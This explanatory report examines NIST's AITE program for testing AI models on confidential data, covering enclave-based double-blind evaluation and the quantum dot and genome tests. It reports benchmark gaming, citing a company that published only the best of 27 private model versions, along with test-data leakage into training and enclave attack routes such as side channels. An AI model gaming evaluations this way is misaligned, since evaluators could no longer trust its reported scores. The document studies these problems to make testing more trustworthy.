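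The older tests worked partly because the software was small. In the 2010 evaluation, algorithms from the two most accurate providers searched a database of 1.6 million people in 0.4 and 1.2 seconds on a computer with 16 processor cores and 192 gigabytes of memory. A general model with a trillion parameters would take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, about five times that computer's memory, and would need specialized processors to answer at a reasonable speed. NIST can obtain larger machines, but adding each model and test will cost far more than adding a face recognition library did.

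Ownership is a harder problem. Face recognition companies were willing to send NIST their compiled software under a promise of confidentiality. Many leading general models are closed, meaning that customers can use them over the internet but the developer keeps the model itself. FRVT's ban on network connections would exclude all of them. If NIST instead sent its test images to a developer's servers, it would again rely on a promise, as it did in the self-reported version of ActEV. It also could not be sure that the model stayed the same, because a developer can update a hosted model without changing its name.

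Developers of general models may also have less reason to take part than face recognition vendors, who sell the ability that NIST tests. Even with contracts at stake, most universities active in face recognition stayed out of the 2018 FRVT, as did some companies that claimed to have the technology. Few customers choose a general model for its skill at reading quantum dot measurements, so AITE will probably need tests closer to what customers buy before developers lose sales by not having a score.

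## How datasets and models pass through AITE

AITE has two kinds of participants. A **data provider** gives NIST an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and a **model provider** submits a model for testing. An organization can ask to join in either role by writing to the AITE team, and must accept the program's participation agreement and rules. NIST's public pages mention the agreement but don't include its text. In the laboratory's GenAI program, NIST gives participants the full agreement when they register, and they must own their algorithms or have the owner's permission to use them. AITE's agreement may well contain similar terms.

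### From a dataset to a published test

A hospital that wants to test models on its scans has to offer NIST a meaningful task and a dataset that nobody else can get. The task must include a question about each scan, such as whether it shows a fracture, and an answer that NIST can score.

NIST then decides whether to accept the offer. In its road map, NIST (2026) says that in the early phases it will select data providers by how easy their tests would be to add and how much impact it expects from them. It does not define impact or explain how it will weigh the two criteria. The launch tests give some idea of what is easy to add. In these tests, the model receives images and text and returns a short answer, which is scored by a formula. The question about fractures fits this pattern, but a task that required doctors to grade written reports would not, because NIST would need the doctors again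 for every new model.

Each accepted task gets a specification and a submission protocol. The first three specifications follow one template that covers the task, the form of the input and output, the size and date of the dataset, the origin of the reference labels, the testing steps and the scoring formula. Each also names a task champion. If a hospital supplied scans, the public could read in the specification what kind they were and who had labeled them, but the scans would stay hidden.

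No outside organization seems to have gone through this process before the launch. NIST employees championed the first tests, and NIST says it will use the initial phase to practice working with external collaborators.

In exchange for its data, the hospital would get what NIST calls "careful measurements of top models" on its own task, without having to run an evaluation itself. Those measurements could help it choose between products, if the ones it is considering are in the program. But the hospital could not publish the scans or share them with a developer while the test was in use.

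NIST tells model providers that no model's training set will include the test data, but it can control only its own copy. The hospital still has the scans and could later license them to an AI company or use them to train its own model. The participation agreement could forbid this, but NIST would have trouble detecting a violation.

### What "controlled unclassified information" means

NIST says it will protect the data and models it receives as controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows US agencies to protect. It can include health records, trade secrets and some export-controlled technical data. A 2010 executive order created the category to replace the various labels that agencies had invented, such as "for official use only".

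Agencies may share CUI only for a lawful government purpose and must keep it on systems that meet security requirements. Staff do not need a security clearance to read it. For a company that submits a model, the promise means that NIST will handle the files like its other sensitive records. NIST employees with a reason to open the files could still do so, so the company would be relying on NIST's access rules and computer security.

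It is less clear how much of this protection exists today. In the road map, NIST lists data security sufficient for operational CUI among the features of AITE "in its full realization", alongside full automation and hundreds of tests. In the FAQs, NIST promises the protection without describing it as a future feature. Both statements can be true if NIST already protects what participants send but is not yet ready to accept data from government operations, such as footage of real emergencies. A hospital would want to clarify this with NIST before sending any patient scans.

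### From a request to the leaderboard

A submitted model has to work with AITE's API (application programming interface), a fixed format for exchanging requests and replies between pieces of software. Using a shared format lets NIST replace one model with another without rewriting the test. For the launch tests, a model needs to do little more than accept up to three images with each prompt. Two of the tests use the same prompt throughout, while the genome test uses a different one for each image.

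A model entered in all three tests would answer 13,641 prompts (641 + 10,000 + 3,000) on 19,641 images, which take up some 10.6 gigabytes. At one second per answer, the run would take a little under four hours. Getting an unfamiliar model to work on NIST's computers could easily take longer.

NIST selects datasets, but it says it will queue all models and test them "first come, first served", as capacity allows, throughout all four phases of the program. A large company's model would get no priority over a university's. The drawback is that the leaderboard will fill in order of application. NIST offers data providers measurements of top models, but the road map has no provision for moving a leading model forward in the queue.

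When a model's turn comes, NIST collects its answers, compares them with the reference labels and computes the score and its 95% interval. It then publishes the result on a leaderboard with the dataset, the task, the model's name and the metric. NIST says it posts results for all submitted systems and names the organizations that submitted them. It also plans to publish summary reports with general analysis at least once a year.

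Publishing every result would prevent companies from hiding their bad ones, a practice that has damaged trust in other leaderboards. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on confidential testing, cites the finding that one leading company tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and then published only the best. On AITE's leaderboard, readers would see all 27. In its road map, however, NIST promises results only for each "eligible" model and does not define the word. A provider could still hide bad results if it could have its model declared ineligible after learning the score. NIST's face recognition program prevented this by recording any withdrawal made after it had received the developer's software.

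A model provider learns how its model performs on a growing number of tasks and how it compares with rivals on the same data, without having to find the data or organize the test. These benefits are probably greatest for a small developer whose own claims few buyers would believe. A famous company has less to gain, and it risks a low public score on a task it did not design its model for. Companies cannot advertise a good score as government approval, because NIST states that its results are not endorsements.

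### The unnamed first model

NIST's public tables give neither the real name of Example Model 1 nor an organization that submitted it. This makes the scores less useful, because readers who knew the name could look up the model's results on public benchmarks and judge whether it was strong or weak for its time. They could also run it on similar images of their own. The omission does not necessarily break the promise of named results, since NIST itself seems to have chosen the model to demonstrate the tests.

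NIST also dates the model's submission four weeks before the specifications, so it may have seen some of the model's answers before it fixed the final wording of the tests. That matters little for an example, and it is sensible to try a test on a model before releasing the test. In a competition, however, a tester who had seen one entrant's answers could adjust the prompt or the formula in that entrant's favor, even unintentionally. Later entrants will face specifications that NIST fixed before those entrants applied.

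NIST does not appear to have announced a second model or a fourth test by early December 2026.

### Four phases of growth

NIST has not set dates for AITE's four phases. It says their scope and timing will depend on its capacity and on how many organizations want to take part.

| Phase | New tests and models accepted | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | A very limited number | Practice building tests and testing models with outside partners |
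| 2. Early growth | A small number | Cover more kinds of tasks and data, and develop ways to score them |
| 3. Accelerated growth | A large number | Scale up the tests, the models and the evaluation techniques |
| 4. Continuous growth | A large and growing number | Sustain growth and adapt to new needs |

NIST's aim of hundreds of tests is ambitious. If it added one test a month to its first three, it would take more than 16 years to reach 200, and at one a week it would take just under four. With 200 tests and 50 models, the leaderboard would have 10,000 scores, so NIST's plan to fully automate the program is nearly necessary. Software can run models and compute scores, but someone still has to check each new dataset's labels.

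NIST also wants to evaluate open-source models and leading models from universities and industry. Many of the leading industry models are closed, and to evaluate those, the program has to solve a problem it did not have with Example Model 1.

### When the owner keeps the weights

A model's **weights** are its learned parameters. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them can use the model. Developers of open models publish the weights, so a tester can download them and run the test without sharing its questions. Companies with closed models keep the weights secret because they cost a great deal to produce and a competitor could use them immediately. The tester has equally good reasons to protect its questions. There are three main ways to bring the model and the questions together.

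| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Who holds the weights | What the parties rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner delivers the weights to the tester | The tester | The owner and the tester | The tester's security and its promise not to misuse the model |
| The tester calls the owner's servers | The tester and the owner's systems | The owner | The owner's promise not to keep the questions |
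| Both send their material to a secure enclave | The tester | The owner | The hardware, and the software running on it |

Sending a model's weights to the evaluator protects the questions best, but few companies will agree to it. Trask and colleagues write that some evaluators do receive weights for high-stakes safety tests that need access to a model's internal workings, but these are generally people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, know of no outside evaluator that has received the unencrypted weights of a leading model just to keep a benchmark secret.

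Sending the questions to the owner's servers is much easier. The tester uses the model as any customer would, and the owner promises not to log the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the enclave pilot, says that such promises "have long kept external test prompts confidential". Even a sincere promise may fail, because the questions reach the company in readable form and one wrongly configured log could carry them into a later training set without anyone noticing.

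AITE's documents do not specify any of the three. The specifications say only that the tester gets "output from model". The rest of NIST's wording fits delivery best. Providers "submit" models, and NIST tests them in a sequestered environment and protects the models it receives as CUI. There would be little to protect if NIST only called a company's servers. But a hosted model could also adhere to an API, and NIST does not rule out hosted models. NIST also does not say whether a submitted model runs on its own machines or in a rented cloud, who may access the weights, or whether it deletes them after the test.

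If NIST called models on outside servers, the hospital's scans would leave the sequestered environment and pass through the computers of every company with a hosted model in the program. The hospital would then have to rely on each company's promise as well as NIST's.

### How a secure enclave works

Normally, whoever controls a computer can read whatever it is processing. A **secure enclave** is a computing environment designed to prevent this. When the enclave starts, the processor generates a key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. An administrator who copied the memory would get unreadable data. The key never leaves the hardware, and the processor destroys it when the enclave stops.

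Encryption is not enough by itself, because a dishonest operator could start a different program from the one it had promised, such as one that copies the test questions to a file. The user therefore needs evidence of what is running. Enclaves provide it through **attestation**, which works as follows:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates with which anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
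2. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software, from the firmware up to the application. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, even by one character.
3. The enclave puts the hashes into a report and signs it. The report also contains a random number that the user has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. The user compares the hashes with those of software that the user, or somebody the user trusts, has inspected. If they match, the user encrypts the data with a key from the same report, and only that enclave can decrypt it.

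This protects one user from the owner of the computer. A test of a closed model has two users who also want to hide things from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires both inspect a program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes everything. They check by attestation that the enclave is running this program, and then each submits their balance.

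The millionaires can read the whole program, but a company may want to hide parts of the code that runs its model. The evaluator could not then tell whether the hidden parts send the questions somewhere. The proposed solution works because even secret code is built from simple operations that are not secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The company blacks out the sensitive passages, and software checks that they call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

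To begin a test, one party rents the enclave, which lets it switch the enclave off but gives it no other privilege. Both parties check the attestation. The owner may supply a mock model, with the same interface but none of the real contents, so that the evaluator can write and try out its code. Next, the owner sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, each through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code, and the enclave runs the test only after both approve. It then releases the result to whichever party they agreed on and shuts down.

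In the general design, only aggregate scores leave the enclave, which would suit AITE well. In its launch tests, models answer with a yes-or-no decision or three probabilities, and a published formula turns the answers into a score, so no person has to read them. NIST also would not need to hide its evaluation code, since it already publishes the method.

### The pilot of August 2026

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops PySyft, the software that coordinates the uploads and approvals, first tried the method in 2024 with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial tested the procedure on a public model and public questions, although *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), a case study of the trial, describes how the weights stayed private to the company and the biology questions to the institute. According to Trask, Yesilyurt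 and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were five rows of a public dataset. With all parties on one call, the trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 96% of the time reading and approving things.

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot with material that really was confidential. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google does not publish. There were two separate evaluations:

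- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

AILuminate is partly hidden. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. For the pilot, MLCommons contributed prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. These prompts covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Leaking such prompts would spoil a benchmark, and some might also help a person who wanted to cause harm.

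The enclave was a single virtual machine on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and one NVIDIA H100, an AI processor with its own confidential mode. It held both Google's weights and AVERI's prompts. Unlike in a scores-only design, the answers left the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its run. Its staff did the grading because judging whether a reply is harmful is harder than checking a "yes" against a label. Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

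The technical report does not give the model's scores, the number of prompts or the running time. It reports that the procedure worked, since two organizations put real secrets into one enclave and completed a test. Trask and colleagues cite a computing overhead of less than 5%, but this figure comes from earlier work by NVIDIA, not from the pilot. They consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, much as in 2024.

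### What the evaluators still had to trust

The pilot did not use the full design. The check on hidden code works only if a model runs entirely on operations from open-source libraries, and Gemini does not. Rewriting it would have taken too much engineering for the project, so part of Google's code remained closed to inspection and outside the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this gap, which is the most serious one because the approved list was supposed to assure the evaluator that hidden code could not send the questions out.

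Google also had several roles in the pilot. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to read a user's data, and that they have little reason to. But Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, the party that was not supposed to see the questions. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation reports, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge "increases the trust placed in it". Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint because, although the source code is open, each build requires private signing keys.

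None of this suggests that Google looked at the questions. To see them, Google would have had to defeat the hardware or misuse the uninspected code, so AVERI had considerably more protection than a promise not to keep logs. But Isaac and colleagues' claim that Google "cannot see" the prompts depends on these assumptions. A pilot on a cloud that neither party owned, with an independent verification service, would have needed fewer of them.

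The hardware can fail too. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal for verifiable safety benchmarks, lists three kinds of known weakness in enclaves: side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from clues such as timing; active attacks on a running enclave; and memory aliasing, in which two addresses secretly lead to the same place in memory. Once a weakness is known, attestation lets users refuse to send data to any enclave whose report shows a vulnerable version, but it cannot recover questions already stolen.

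Model size is a more immediate limit. The H100 in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models. A trillion-parameter model, at 1,000 gigabytes, would need at least 13 H100s. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to use clusters of enclaves joined by encrypted connections. The team behind the 2024 trial had already warned that the timing of messages between processors in such clusters could reveal details of the model.

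Some proposed evaluations require even more from an enclave, because the evaluator wants to inspect a model's internal computations as well as its answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a design for this. It judges the underlying hardware ready for production, but the layer that would expose the internal signals still has to be built and tested. AITE needs only the answers, so it could work without that layer.

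### NIST's agreement with OpenMined

NIST already had a connection to the pilot's technology, though it was not among the organizations that announced the pilot. On March 27, 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is separate from the division that runs AITE, announced a research and development agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the partners will use PySyft to study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems, for example their effect on workers' productivity.

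The announcement does not mention AITE, which opened four months later, and NIST has not said that AITE will use enclaves. The two projects would fit together well because the agreement covers both owners of sensitive data and AI developers, and AITE has to satisfy both groups. MLCommons has already done something similar in medicine with MedPerf, a platform that evaluates models on data that never leave the hospital. Trask and colleagues report that it has also run encrypted medical imaging models in the same kind of Google enclave as the pilot.

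AITE would have an easier task than AVERI in some respects, because NIST could show every model provider the same scoring program, and each provider would have to review it only once. NIST would still have to examine the code that came with each closed model, and that work would grow with the number of models in the queue. It would also have to decide where to put the enclave. If the enclave ran on a model owner's cloud, NIST would face the same problem as AVERI. If it ran on NIST's own computers, the company would instead have to trust the chip makers to keep NIST from reading its weights.

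## The quantum dot test

Physicists want to use quantum dots as qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by storing information in the spin of a trapped electron. AITE's quantum dot test covers an early step in that work, in which a physicist looks at a picture and decides whether a device contains a dot.

### Why the voltages need tuning

Metal electrodes called gates sit above the semiconductor and create the electric fields that hold one or a few electrons in a dot. Plunger gates mainly set how many electrons a dot holds, and barrier gates control how easily electrons move between dots. A single dot typically takes four to six gates, according to *Colloquium*, a review of automated tuning (Zwolak and Taylor, 2021).

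Nobody can look up the right voltages in advance. Impurities and small manufacturing variations make every device different, and the best settings can change after a chip warms up and cools again. Each gate also disturbs its neighbors. *Automatic Charge State Tuning of 300 mm FDSOI Quantum Dots* (2026) notes that devices vary between wafers and production runs, so copying settings from one device to another is impractical. Researchers have mostly tuned by hand, measuring, looking at the result and adjusting the voltages. Tuning even two dots this way is slow, and doing it for thousands is not feasible.

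### How to read a charge stability diagram

The picture they look at is a charge stability diagram. To make one, researchers step through the voltages of two plunger gates and record the signal from a nearby sensor at each combination. The sensor is sensitive enough to register a single electron. The diagram has one voltage on each axis and shows the signal as brightness or color. A line appears wherever an electron enters a dot, leaves it or crosses to another one. The pattern of lines reveals the state of the device:

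- **No dot:** there is no regular pattern of lines.
- **Single dot:** the lines are roughly parallel. Their slope indicates whether the dot sits on the left, on the right or in the center.
- **Double dot:** two sets of lines cross, because each dot responds mostly to its own gate. They form a honeycomb, and each cell corresponds to a fixed number of electrons on each dot, such as one on the left and two on the right.

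These states can blend into one another. As the barrier between two dots gets lower, the honeycomb gradually turns into the parallel lines of one large dot. A small part of a diagram can also include parts of two states. Each answer therefore consists of three probabilities instead of the name of one state.

### The images and their labels

For each trial, the model receives one patch of a diagram and a fixed prompt, whose wording is not in the specification. It must answer with three numbers, such as 0.05 for no dot, 0.15 for a single dot and 0.80 for a double dot. The 641 patches take up about half a gigabyte. NIST does not disclose which devices they show or how many full diagrams they come from. If many come from the same few diagrams, the test is less varied than it would be with 641 patches from different diagrams.

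The labels come from an algorithm that turns each diagram into a wireframe and computes the probabilities from its geometry. NIST does not name the algorithm, but the description closely matches the one that Weber and Zwolak (2023), in *GANNET*, describe. Both are champions of the AITE test. GANNET works like this:

1. It starts from a black-and-white mask that shows only the lines. A person still has to choose some of the settings for making the mask.
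2. From many points in the mask, it measures the distance to the nearest line in every direction. It discards measurements that seem to have hit a speck of noise or slipped through a gap.
3. It fits a polygon to the measurements around each point. A hexagon suggests a double dot, for example, and a quadrilateral a single dot in the center.
4. It groups the polygons by orientation and divides the diagram into regions.
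5. It splits the central region into single and double dot according to how hexagonal the cells are.

Each pixel gets five probabilities because GANNET distinguishes left, central and right single dots. NIST could get its three probabilities by adding the single-dot probabilities and averaging over the patch, though it does not explicitly describe this step.

Weber and Zwolak tested GANNET on 112 simulated diagrams, for which they knew the true states. It labeled about 97% of pixels correctly at up to three times the noise of their reference measurements, and 93% at five times. The double dot was the most fragile state. The true states in real measurements are unknown, so the researchers inspected those results and consulted two outside experts.

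AITE's check by four experts is more thorough. But a person who can see that a patch mostly shows a double dot can still hardly tell whether the probability should be 0.7 or 0.8. NIST's results page overstates the experts' role by calling the labels "expert-labeled", when the experts only confirmed what the algorithm had assigned.

It is also unclear what the probabilities mean. *From Simulation to Experiment* (Díaz Moreno, Khalili et al., 2025), a study from Zwolak's group, uses similar labels to describe how much of a patch each state occupies. A patch that is half single dot and half double dot is then labelled 0, 0.5, 0.5, even if its contents are clear. NIST's specification uses the term "posterior probability" for each state, which suggests that the numbers represent uncertainty instead. Unless the prompt explains which interpretation applies, a model could classify the picture perfectly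 under one and lose points because the scoring uses the other.

Developers can practice on *QFlow 2.0*, a public NIST dataset. Díaz Moreno and colleagues used 756 small, hand-labeled measurements from it. The 2023 workshop report *Data Needs and Challenges for Quantum Dot Devices Automation* called for a large open-access database to compare tuning methods. Weber and Zwolak also see a use for restricted data, because companies are starting to sell tuning software and buyers need an independent way to check the sellers' claims.

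### Squared error as a score

NIST subtracts the label from the model's answer for each of the three states, squares the differences and averages them. It then averages over all images:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/3) Σⱼ (answerᵢⱼ − labelᵢⱼ)²

Here i runs over the n = 641 images and j over the three states. Suppose the label is 0, 0, 1, meaning the image certainly shows a double dot, and the model outputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.6. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.16, and their average is about 0.087. A perfect prediction scores 0. The worst possible score is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.667, which a model gets by putting all the probability on a wrong state when the label is certain.

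The squares give a model a reason to report what it actually believes. Suppose it thinks that a patch shows a double dot with a probability of 70% and a single dot with 30%, and that the label will be certain either way. If it reports q for the double dot and 1 − q for the single dot, its expected score is

(2/3) × [0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q²]

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.14. Reporting certainty (q = 1.0) gives 0.20, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.167. If the score used plain differences instead of squares, the best strategy would be to exaggerate and report 1.0. The same argument applies to labels that describe a mixture, where the best report for each state is the label's expected value under the model's probabilities.

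### A constant answer beats the first model

A model could skip the images altogether and answer one third for every state. If the label is a, b, c, its score on that image is

[(a − 1/3)² + (b − 1/3)² + (c − 1/3)²] / 3 = (a² + b² + c² − 1/3) / 3

The second form follows because a, b and c add up to 1. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so a² + b² + c² is at most 1. The score is therefore at most (1 − 1/3) / 3 = 2/9, or about 0.222. It reaches this limit when the label is certain and is lower for mixed labels, such as 0.056 for the label (0, 0.5, 0.5).

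Lower scores are better, so Example Model 1, at 0.27, did worse than the constant answer, which would score 0.222 on the same images whatever their labels. Even the lower end of the model's interval, 0.24, is above 0.222. A later entrant could take first place on the leaderboard by giving the constant answer for every image.

NIST could prevent this misunderstanding by publishing the constant answer's score next to the models'. Díaz Moreno and colleagues did so in their comparison of five types of small neural network. On real measurements, the constant answer had an error of 0.723 on their scale, which adds up five states instead of averaging three. Even the weakest networks improved on it by about 0.33. These networks had at most 3.9 million parameters and had trained only on simulated diagrams, so a small specialized program can evidently learn the patterns. Scoring one of them on AITE's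 own images would show how much room for improvement there is.

The study also supports NIST's decision to test on real measurements, because the type of network that did best on simulated diagrams was not the best on real ones.

### Overconfidence as an explanation

Example Model 1 may have used information in the images despite its score of 0.27. If all the labels are certain and the model always put its full confidence in one state, it would score 0 for each right answer and 2/3 for each wrong one. An average of 0.27 would then mean that it was wrong on 0.27 / 0.667 = 40% of the images and right on about 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

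The table compares several ways of answering, all with certain labels.

| Way of answering | Score |
|---|---|
| Right on every image, fully confident | 0 |
| Right on 60%, gives its choice 0.6 and the others 0.2 each | 0.187 |
| One third for every state | 0.222 |
| Right on 60%, fully confident | 0.267 |
| Random state, fully confident | 0.444 |

The second and fourth rows describe equally accurate models that differ only in confidence, and that difference determines whether they beat the constant answer. A fully confident model has to be right on more than two thirds of the images to beat it.

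The published interval suggests that overconfidence is the right explanation. Its width depends on how much the scores vary from image to image, and they vary most when every score is either 0 or 2/3. For 641 images and an average of 0.27, that extreme case gives an interval from about 0.245 to 0.295, which is almost exactly what NIST reports. A model that hedged its answers would have a narrower interval. The interval could also be wide for other reasons, such as NIST resampling whole diagrams instead of patches, or some answers not being valid probabilities. The specification does not cover how NIST scores answers whose probabilities do not add up to 1.

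Even so, a model may not need any skill to be right on 60% of the images. If 60% of them show a double dot, a model that always answers "double dot" with full confidence gets the same score. NIST has not published the share of images showing each state, so nobody outside NIST can tell whether Example Model 1 could read the diagrams.

### A public benchmark of calibration plots

Other researchers have tested many more models on similar pictures. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a public benchmark of 243 samples, released in April 2026. It covers plots that physicists use to calibrate quantum computers, mainly ones built from superconducting circuits or neutral atoms. Of the samples, 186 are simulated. Each sample has six questions, which ask a model to describe the plot, judge the outcome, explain its significance, assess a fitted curve, extract numbers and diagnose the problem.

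Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the general models when given no worked examples, averaging 72.3 out of 100. Across the 18 models, scores ranged from 65 to 91 for describing a plot, but only from 37 to 75 for diagnosis. The models generally identified the features but often misinterpreted them. They also tended to report success, classifying 60.7% of the experiments with poorly chosen settings as normal. This error differs from putting too much probability on one state, but it would also lead a laboratory to stop tuning too early.

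Examples helped the strongest models a great deal. When Cao and colleagues included a labeled plot of each possible outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 60.5 to 89.4 on diagnosis. Several open models got worse, including Qwen3.5-35B, which fell from 50.6 to 33.9. AITE supplies only one image per prompt, so it includes no example plots of single or double dots. Its scores may therefore understate what a leading model could do in a laboratory that can supply old diagrams as examples.

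Many of QCalEval's creators work for NVIDIA, which also trains models for this task. NVIDIA's first such model, Ising Calibration 1, averaged 74.7 without examples. NVIDIA has since released version 1.5, trained partly on quantum dot data, and describes it as competitive with leading closed models. The announcement's text gives no absolute scores, but it reports an 86.68% improvement with examples. The first version averaged about 44 on the three QCalEval questions that are posed with examples, so the new one should score around 83 if the percentage refers to that average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 85.2. All of these scores are on public questions that developers can study.

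### From a patch to a working device

To tune a device, researchers first cool it and check its gates, then look for voltages that produce the desired number of dots. Classifying patches is part of this second phase, called coarse tuning. Afterwards, researchers still have to compensate for the gates' effects on one another, load the right number of electrons and adjust the couplings precisely enough to operate a qubit.

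In *Autotuning of double dot devices in situ with machine learning* (2019), Zwolak, McJunkin and colleagues used a classifier with the same three states as AITE's to tune a real device. At each step, the system measured a patch, computed the three probabilities and used them to choose the next voltages. The classifier was right on 97.7% of simulated patches and 81.9% of real ones.

The researchers started 45 runs and stopped seven for technical reasons. They excluded another 13 in which the classifier mistook single dots for double dots, because its training data contained few examples of some single-dot patterns. Of the remaining 25 runs, 12 of the 14 that started near the target succeeded, but only 2 of the 11 that started far away did. Counting the 13 excluded runs as failures, the system tuned the device in 14 of 38 attempts, or 37%.

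Most of the distant runs failed because the probabilities barely changed from one patch to the next, so the system had no direction to follow. Zwolak and colleagues then repeated the tuning on a large recorded diagram with a retrained classifier. Changing only the size of the system's first steps raised the success rate from 45.2% to 74.6%. Successful tuning therefore depends on the search strategy as well as the classifier.

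Specialized software has since done much more. Carlsson, Saez-Mollejo and colleagues (2025), in *Automated All-RF Tuning for Spin Qubit Readout and Control*, report a median tuning time of about 15 minutes for a spin qubit. Their routine found qubits at 12 different settings in under 17 hours.

General models have also begun to run quantum experiments, though on other hardware. In *Case Study*, Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol calibrate a new superconducting chip at MIT. Researchers had spent several months working out what information the agent needed, including example plots of good and failed measurements. On the four simpler qubits, they stepped in to improve only 4 of 40 measurements. With a tunable qubit, whose signal was faint, the agent needed much more help and at one point accepted a scan that was not good enough. AITE's test is closer to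 judging a scan than to the rest of the agent's work, since models have to interpret a noisy picture but never decide what to measure next.

NIST calls the present task a "basic ability" and plans to add harder ones as models improve. NIST could test how well models choose voltages without connecting the models to a live device. As in the experiment on the recorded diagram, a model could request one patch at a time from a hidden diagram and try to find the double dot in as few steps as possible.

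## The genome variant test

Medical laboratories sequence a patient's DNA and list the places where it differs from a standard human genome, because some of those differences cause disease. The lists contain errors, so people check doubtful entries against images of the sequencing data. AITE's genome test covers this kind of checking.

### From DNA fragments to a list of variants

A human genome has about three billion letters, and each person has two copies, one from each parent. Sequencing machines read fragments, called **reads**, because they cannot read a copy from end to end. They collect enough reads to cover every position many times. *PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2* (Olson, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 contest in which the short reads were 151 letters long and covered a typical position 35 times. Two newer technologies produced reads of roughly 15,000 and 50,000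 letters.

Software then places each read where it best matches a **reference genome**, a standard human sequence. This step is called **alignment**. Suppose 35 reads cover a position where the reference has an A. If about half of them have a G, the person probably inherited a G from one parent and an A from the other. If all of them have a G, both inherited copies do. If only one read has a G, it is probably a reading error. Deciding which differences are real is called **variant calling**. The resulting list gives each variant's position, the letters in the reference and the letters in the person's DNA.

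Variant calling works very well in most of the genome. The contest scored entries from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the share of real variants found with the share of reported variants that were real. The best entry using only short reads scored 0.997 overall, but 0.969 in regions where reads are hard to place, which is about ten times as far from a perfect score.

Most of these regions are repetitive, so a short read may fit equally well in two places. For example, Wagner, Olson and colleagues (2022) note in *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads* that the DNA repair gene *PMS2* has a defective copy elsewhere in the genome, and that many stretches of the two are identical. If the software places reads from the copy on the gene, the differences between the two look like variants in the patient.

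### Why experts look at pictures

To measure how often software makes such mistakes, researchers need a genome whose variants they already know. Different methods for identifying those variants give different results at some positions, and a person has to decide which result is right.

Experts usually make this decision in a genome browser, a program that stacks the aligned reads as horizontal bars and marks every letter that differs from the reference. A variant inherited from one parent appears as a column of identical marks in about half the bars. If the stack is twice as high as usual, the alignment software may have placed reads from two similar regions in the same location, and the marks may not be variants.

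People can also judge variants quickly from pictures. In *SV-plaudit* (Belyeu, Nicholas and colleagues, 2018), nine researchers each judged 1,350 supposed large variants in an hour, or one every 2.7 seconds. In *A crowdsourced set of curated structural variants for the human genome* (Chapman, Spies and colleagues, 2020), 61 people judged 1,295 supposed insertions and deletions, at an average of 47 seconds each. The seven experts among them agreed with one another 93% of the time. In two cases, people saw no variant because it was in another part of the same repeat, just outside the image. AITE's images also show small regions, so the same could happen with them.

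### Genome in a Bottle

Justin Zook, the champion of AITE's genome test, is also the contact for Genome in a Bottle, a NIST-hosted consortium that grew out of meetings in 2011 and 2012. The consortium has characterized the genomes of seven people: a woman in Utah and two families of three, one Ashkenazi Jewish and one Han Chinese. A laboratory can obtain the DNA, sequence it, and compare the variants it finds with the consortium's list.

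The most thoroughly studied of these genomes belongs to the son in the Ashkenazi family, known as HG002. Wagner and colleagues' list for him has about 3.4 million single-letter variants and 0.5 million short insertions and deletions. To check a near-final version, specialists compared it with lists from their own software and inspected a random selection of the disagreements. The near-final list was right in 433 of 452 inspected disagreements (96%) in regions that an older version had covered, and in 422 of 463 (91%) in regions that the new version added.

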